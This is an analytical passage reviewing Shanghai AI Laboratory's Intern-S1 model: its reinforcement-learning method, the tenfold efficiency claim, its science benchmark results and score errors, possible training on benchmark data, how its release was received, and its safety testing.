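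For Intern-S1, a randomly chosen strong model wrote each reference answer. The reward model POLAR compared Intern-S1's final answer with the reference and ignored the chain of thought. Dou and colleagues had already tried the method on InternLM3, whose average over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. A rival reward model ten times POLAR's size raised it to only 60.5. Fine-tuning InternLM3 directly on the reference answers left it at 56.4, so the improvement didn't come simply from copying good answers. A likely weakness is that POLAR can give a low score to an answer that is better than the reference but very different from it.

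Intern-S1 wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team classed an answer as good if its reward was higher than expected (a positive advantage) and as bad otherwise. This let them use the same training method for physics problems and conversations. For problems with known answers, the team first had a smaller model try each one eight times, then dropped the problems it always solved because they were too easy, and those it solved at most twice because many were ambiguous or came with wrong answers.

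### Why the usual methods became unstable

GRPO, a common way of training reasoning models, and variants such as DAPO can adjust a model several times using the same batch of answers. To keep the changes small, they calculate a ratio for each token:

ratio = probability after the adjustment ÷ probability before it

If the ratio passes a set limit, the token stops contributing to the training. This is called clipping.

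The ratio is unreliable for a mixture of experts. One program generates the answers and another does the training, and they round numbers slightly differently. This usually hardly matters, but when two experts have nearly equal scores, the difference can lead the router to choose another expert, which may change the token's probability a lot. Storing numbers in a single byte to save time makes this worse. The training adjustments can also change which experts the router chooses. The ratio can then cross the limit for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

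The Chinese company MiniMax had similar trouble with its own mixture-of-experts model. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a mismatch between the two programs stopped rewards from rising until the company used more precise numbers in the model's output layer. MiniMax also found that clipping tended to exclude words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

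Shanghai AI Laboratory had already developed a method without this kind of clipping, called OREAL. It trains a model to imitate its good answers and avoid its bad ones. The version for Intern-S1 minimises:

L = λ₁ · L_good + λ₂ · L_bad + L_explore

- **L_good** is the usual −log p penalty, applied to the good answers. Reducing it makes them more likely.
- **L_bad** applies to the bad answers, and reducing it makes them less likely.
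- **L_explore** discourages changes that would make the model too sure of itself.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between imitation and avoidance.

Some evidence suggests that imitation isn't enough. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters was trained only on its own good answers, and within 20 steps its output had shrunk to almost nothing. Models two or three times larger didn't collapse, but they stopped improving. All of these models are far smaller than Intern-S1, which may behave differently.

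The original OREAL trains an extra model to work out which tokens contributed to a good answer. The team removed this model to save computation, but Intern-S1's entropy then fell quickly, meaning it stopped trying different approaches. To prevent this, the team added L_explore, which limits changes to the 20% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety. The team trained Intern-S1 with and without the term. With it, entropy held at about 0.2 and accuracy kept rising.

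The training ran for 600 steps. The team then averaged the parameters of several saved versions that scored best on its evaluation set. If that set included the benchmarks the team later reported results on, this selection would have raised Intern-S1's scores a little.

OREAL avoids clipping, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between the two programs. According to *Intern-S1-Pro*, the laboratory addressed the mismatch in the successor by recording which experts handle each token while the model writes an answer, then using the same experts during training. It also replaced OREAL with a different objective.

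### The tenfold claim

The introduction to *Intern-S1* claims top results with ten times less reinforcement-learning time than "recent work", citing *MiniMax-M1*. The conclusion instead claims a tenfold reduction in cost compared with "publicly available baselines", which it doesn't name. The team published neither the time nor the cost for Intern-S1.

MiniMax did report that its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, so with a tenfold saving Intern-S1 would have needed about 26,000, or roughly two days on the same number of chips. This is possible, but some of the saving would come from model size, because MiniMax-M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as Intern-S1 uses for text.

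The team's closest measurement comes from a different model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that it trained on mathematics using either its own method of selecting data or DAPO's. Scores on AIME 2024 rose much faster with its own method. But the comparison counts training steps, which can take different amounts of time, especially when the software generates many answers and then throws them away. *MiniMax-M1* reports a similar experiment with the same size of Qwen2.5, in which MiniMax's method matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps. Neither experiment shows that Shanghai's method is faster than MiniMax's, let alone ten times faster.

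## How good is Intern-S1 at science, and how was its release received?

In the laboratory's own tests, Intern-S1 beat the leading models of mid-2025, open and closed, at predicting the properties of materials and, by a smaller margin, at problems about small molecules. It tied with the best of them on general chemistry and fell behind several on proteins and graduate-level science questions. It also beat Qwen3, the model its developers started from, on every test the two have in common. But its two biggest gains over Qwen3 are on benchmarks that come with training data, and the technical report doesn't say whether Intern-S1 was trained on that data.

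### The science tests

*Intern-S1* reports results on four text-only science benchmarks. SmolInstruct has 14 kinds of small-molecule task, such as predicting the product of a reaction. ChemBench has undergraduate and graduate chemistry questions, and its creators designed it to compare language models with expert chemists. MatBench has 13 tasks that each involve predicting a property of a material. ProteinLMBench has 944 multiple-choice questions about the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

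The table lists these four first, then four general tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are open Chinese models, and the last three columns are for closed American models.

| Benchmark | Intern-S1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Grok-4 | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolInstruct | 51.0 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| ChemBench | 83.4 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
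| MatBench | 75.0 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 |
| ProteinLMBench | 63.1 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 62.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77.3 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 51.4 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.5 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| IFEval | 86.7 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 |

Intern-S1's most impressive result is its seven-point lead on MatBench. On SmolInstruct, its closest rival is Kimi K2, another open model, which is 2.9 points behind. Its ChemBench lead over Grok-4 is about three questions out of 2,788, so the two are level.

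The team counts GPQA as a test of general reasoning, but its questions are graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Intern-S1 scores below all three closed models on it, as well as below DeepSeek-R1-0528 and, slightly, Kimi K2. On the three benchmarks in the team's science average (SmolInstruct, ChemBench and MatBench), Intern-S1 averages 69.8 and Grok-4 averages 66.2, but adding ProteinLMBench and GPQA puts Grok-4 slightly ahead, at 70.4 to 70.0. Intern-S1's advantage seems to be in specialised material, such as molecular notation, more than in scientific reasoning as a whole.

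Intern-S1 also came first on four of five science tests with images:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Intern-S1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFE | Scientific images from five disciplines | 44.3 | 43.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.9 | 63.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| MSEarth-MCQ | Figures from earth science | 65.7 | 61.0 (o3) |
| XLRS-Bench | Very large satellite and aerial images | 55.0 | 50.9 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
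| PHYSICS | Problems from PhD qualifying exams | 44.0 | 47.9 (o3) |

The leads on SFE and MicroVQA amount to only about ten questions each, so they are much less secure than the lead of about 130 questions on MSEarth-MCQ. XLRS-Bench is unusual because two older open models also beat all three closed ones. Its images average 8,500 pixels on each side, so the scores may depend partly on how well a model handles very large images.

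On general tests, Intern-S1 was the best open model that accepts images, but it had weak competition. The other two, InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each scored about 11 on AIME 2025. Intern-S1 matched the text-only DeepSeek-R1-0528 on MMLU-Pro but trailed it by less than one problem on AIME and by 3.3 points on GPQA.

### What the added training achieved

The laboratory's own work raised Intern-S1's scores above Qwen3's by 22.9 points on MatBench, 22.3 on SmolInstruct, 7.6 on ChemBench and 3.3 on ProteinLMBench. Scores also rose by 6.2 points on GPQA and 4.5 on AIME, so learning more science didn't make the model worse at other things, at least on these tests.

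The comparison can't show which changes to Qwen3 were responsible for the difference. To make Intern-S1, the team trained on trillions more tokens of text, introduced a new tokenizer, trained on images, and applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Separating the effects would have required training more versions of the model, each without one of these changes. That is expensive with 241 billion parameters, but the team could have used a small model, as it did when choosing its starting point.

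Intern-S1-mini's results are some evidence that the gains weren't a fluke. It scored higher than Qwen3-8B by 14.6 points on SmolInstruct, 15.4 on ChemBench and 16.4 on MatBench.

However, some of the mini version's published scores are wrong. The text of *Intern-S1* gives the mini version's MatBench score as 75.0, 20.7 points ahead of the nearest open rival, but the table in the same report has 61.6, only 7.3 points ahead. InternLM's *Intern-S1* page on GitHub has 61.55, so the table is almost certainly right. Someone probably copied the 75.0 from the large model's results.

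The same slip seems to have happened with ProteinLMBench. The table gives the mini version 63.1, the same score as the large model, while the GitHub page gives it 58.47. The team wrote that the mini version came first on 11 of 17 benchmarks, which is correct if it scored 58.47, but with 63.1 the count would be 12. At 58.47 the mini version is slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, which scored 59.1, so the added training apparently didn't measurably improve its knowledge of proteins. The large model's scores are the same in the table and on the GitHub page.

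### Did Intern-S1 practise for the tests?

SmolInstruct is mainly a training set of about 3.3 million questions and answers for teaching chemistry to language models, but its creators set part of it aside for testing. The Intern-S1 Team tested on that official part but didn't say whether the model was trained on the rest. MatBench, a collection of datasets, also has fixed divisions between training and test examples.

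Learning from the training portion would be legitimate, and useful to a chemist who needs exactly these predictions. But it would change the meaning of the comparison with Grok-4 or o3, which may never have been trained on the same tasks. A high score would then show that Intern-S1 had learned these 14 tasks, but not necessarily that it had a better general understanding of molecules.

The gains fit this explanation, but not perfectly. Intern-S1 improved by more than 22 points on both SmolInstruct and MatBench, which come with training material, and by much less on ChemBench, which is only a test. But it gained only 3.3 points on ProteinLMBench, which also comes with training material.

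Later models provide indirect evidence that the laboratory's models may be strongest on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. *Intern-S1-Pro* compares Intern-S1's successor with Biology-Instructions, a specialist biology model, and states that both were trained on the same underlying dataset. On that dataset's benchmark, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5, while the best general rival, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 12.0. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports a similar lead for the newer Intern-S2-Preview-397B. But that model scored 61.5 on MolecularIQ, whose creators held out 849 molecules on the basis of their structure, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 76.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 66.8.

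### Claims without figures

The team wrote in the abstract of *Intern-S1* that the model surpasses the best closed models at planning the synthesis of molecules, predicting reaction conditions and predicting whether crystals are stable. The report gives no separate scores for these tasks, only one overall score each for SmolInstruct and MatBench, and a model can lead overall while losing on many individual tasks. If the SmolInstruct score is a plain average over 14 tasks, a 41-point lead on one task would be enough to produce the whole 2.9-point lead over Kimi K2. For one task to produce the MatBench lead, Intern-S1 would have to be 92 points ahead on it, so it was probably ahead on several of the 13 tasks.

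The report compares Intern-S1 only with other general models. MatBench comes with a reference program, Automatminer, that specialises in predicting material properties, but the team didn't include its results. A materials scientist can therefore use the scores to choose between chatbots, but not to judge whether any of them is better than the specialised software they already have.

### Where Intern-S1 stands now

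Six of the science benchmarks also appear in *Intern-S1-Pro*, along with results for newer closed models:

| Benchmark | Intern-S1 | Intern-S1-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolInstruct | 51.0 | 74.8 | 58.3 | 48.2 |
| MatBench | 75.0 | 72.8 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| SFE | 44.3 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 47.5 |
| MicroVQA | 63.9 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 60.4 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | 65.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
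| XLRS-Bench | 55.0 | 52.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, passed Intern-S1 on four of the six benchmarks, though only narrowly on MSEarth-MCQ. Intern-S1's MatBench score is still the highest in the table.

Intern-S1-Pro is four times the size of Intern-S1 and scored much higher on SmolInstruct, but it scored slightly lower on four of the other tests. The comparison isn't exact because the laboratory turned off Intern-S1-Pro's chain of thought for every test in the table except SFE and XLRS-Bench, while Intern-S1 normally had it on.

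Test settings may also explain Intern-S1-Pro's most striking result. On SciReasoner, a collection of 149 scientific tasks, it scored 55.5, while its four rivals scored between 11.9 and 15.3. A few months later, *Intern-S2-Preview* reported scores between 45.0 and 61.2 for newer models from the same four companies. The newer models were better, but an apparent gain of 33 to 48 points for all four companies suggests that the laboratory had also changed how it ran the test. Intern-S2-Preview-397B scored 64.0, less than three points ahead of GPT-5.5.

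That newer model leads by a wide margin at some specialised tasks, such as generating crystal structures, where it scored 67.9 and the best rival scored 16.8. It trails on ResearchClawBench, which gives an AI agent the raw data and related literature behind a real paper and has it do the research itself. Intern-S2-Preview-397B scored 18.4, and even the best model in the comparison, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored only 23.4.

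Much smaller models also reportedly match Intern-S1-Pro on some scientific tasks. On the model card for the 35-billion-parameter *Intern-S2-Preview*, the laboratory describes its performance as comparable to Intern-S1-Pro's on several core scientific tasks. Another Shanghai institute has released MKB, a model with about 11 billion parameters that works with DNA, RNA, proteins, small molecules, weather data and medical images. MKB and Intern-S1-Pro each did better on ten of 20 biology tasks, according to *面向科学理解与生成，多模态科学基础模型“神珍”上线* (江, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. 江 doesn't say who ran the tests. If the result is accurate, a biologist could get similar performance on these tasks from a model about a ninetieth of the size.

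### Downloads, use and publicity

At some point after October 2025, InternLM's *Intern-S1* collection on Hugging Face listed 55,700 downloads of the full model, 3,340 of the mini version and 1,980 of the compressed FP8 version. Hugging Face usually displays downloads for the past month, so the totals were probably higher.

These download numbers are hard to interpret. The full model needs eight data-centre chips and the mini version needs a single chip, yet the full model was downloaded 17 times as often. Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly may have inflated the count. The gap in user likes was much smaller, with 250 for the full model and 102 for the mini version.

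On GitHub, *Intern-S1* had 666 stars (little more than bookmarks), 33 forks (copies that other people can modify) and 16 open issues on 5 February 2026, which are signs of modest interest from developers. The page had also covered its successor, Intern-S1-Pro, since that model's release the day before, so a few of the stars may be for the newer model. The 35-billion-parameter *Intern-S2-Preview* had 6,982 downloads in the month to late June 2026, far fewer than Intern-S1's figure, although it is much easier to run.

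The clearest use of Intern-S1 has been inside Shanghai AI Laboratory, where engineers expanded it into Intern-S1-Pro, then used Intern-S1-Pro to write some of the worked solutions that trained Intern-S2-Preview. The comparison with MKB is a small sign of outside recognition, since it uses Intern-S1-Pro as the standard to surpass. None of this shows that a chemist or biologist has made a discovery with Intern-S1.

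Official publicity has been more enthusiastic. In February 2026 the Shanghai government republished a Shanghai Observer story about Intern-S1-Pro. The story repeats the laboratory's description of the model as the largest open-source model of its kind, and a claim that it can solve problems at the level of the international mathematics and physics olympiads. It also presents the model as progress towards running AI on Chinese computing technology. It quotes no outside scientist, so it is evidence of official support but not of the model's quality.

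The April 2026 edition of the European Open Source AI Index, which is independent of the laboratory, describes the information on Intern-S1-Pro's model card as "surface-level". The index doesn't test scientific ability.

### Safety

Intern-S1's developers gave it some safety training. They chose example answers partly for safety, and safety was one of 11 categories in the fine-tuning data. For reinforcement learning, they used prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection that includes attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. This training probably taught Intern-S1 to refuse some dangerous requests.

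*Intern-S1* has no results on how often the model refuses requests, or on whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *Intern-S1-Pro* doesn't include such a test either. For the newest series, the laboratory added safety examples to the fine-tuning data and removed unsafe tasks from the agent training, but *Intern-S2-Preview* reports no test of hazardous abilities. The laboratory did publish a separate study of the risks from advanced AI in July 2025, the month it released Intern-S1.

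There are good reasons to release scientific models openly. A hospital or company can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. A university can adapt it to a field too small to interest a commercial developer. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, but researchers can keep using the same version of an open one for years, which makes their results easier to repeat.

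The worry about misuse is also reasonable, because planning a chemical synthesis is useful for making both medicines and poisons. A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests and block suspicious users. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or block people who run their own copies, and it can't take the weights back, so any testing needs to happen before the release.

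The risk Intern-S1 added depends on what people could already get elsewhere. It scores about the same as Grok-4 on ChemBench, so someone looking for general chemistry knowledge would have gained little from it. Its advantage over other open models was greater on specialised problems, and it scored far higher on SmolInstruct than Qwen3, which was already available to everyone. The most useful safety test would be to compare Intern-S1 with Qwen3 on hazardous chemistry and biology under controlled conditions. If the two performed alike, the release probably added little danger. A lead as large as the one on SmolInstruct would have given the laboratory a strong reason to add safeguards or hold back the weights.

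The question becomes more urgent as the models move from answering questions to designing things. Intern-S2-Preview-397B can propose proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common approach to developing drugs. It scored 4.4 on the laboratory's own test of this skill, and the best rival scored 2.4. Both scores are low, but a hazard assessment of the 2025 model wouldn't cover this ability.
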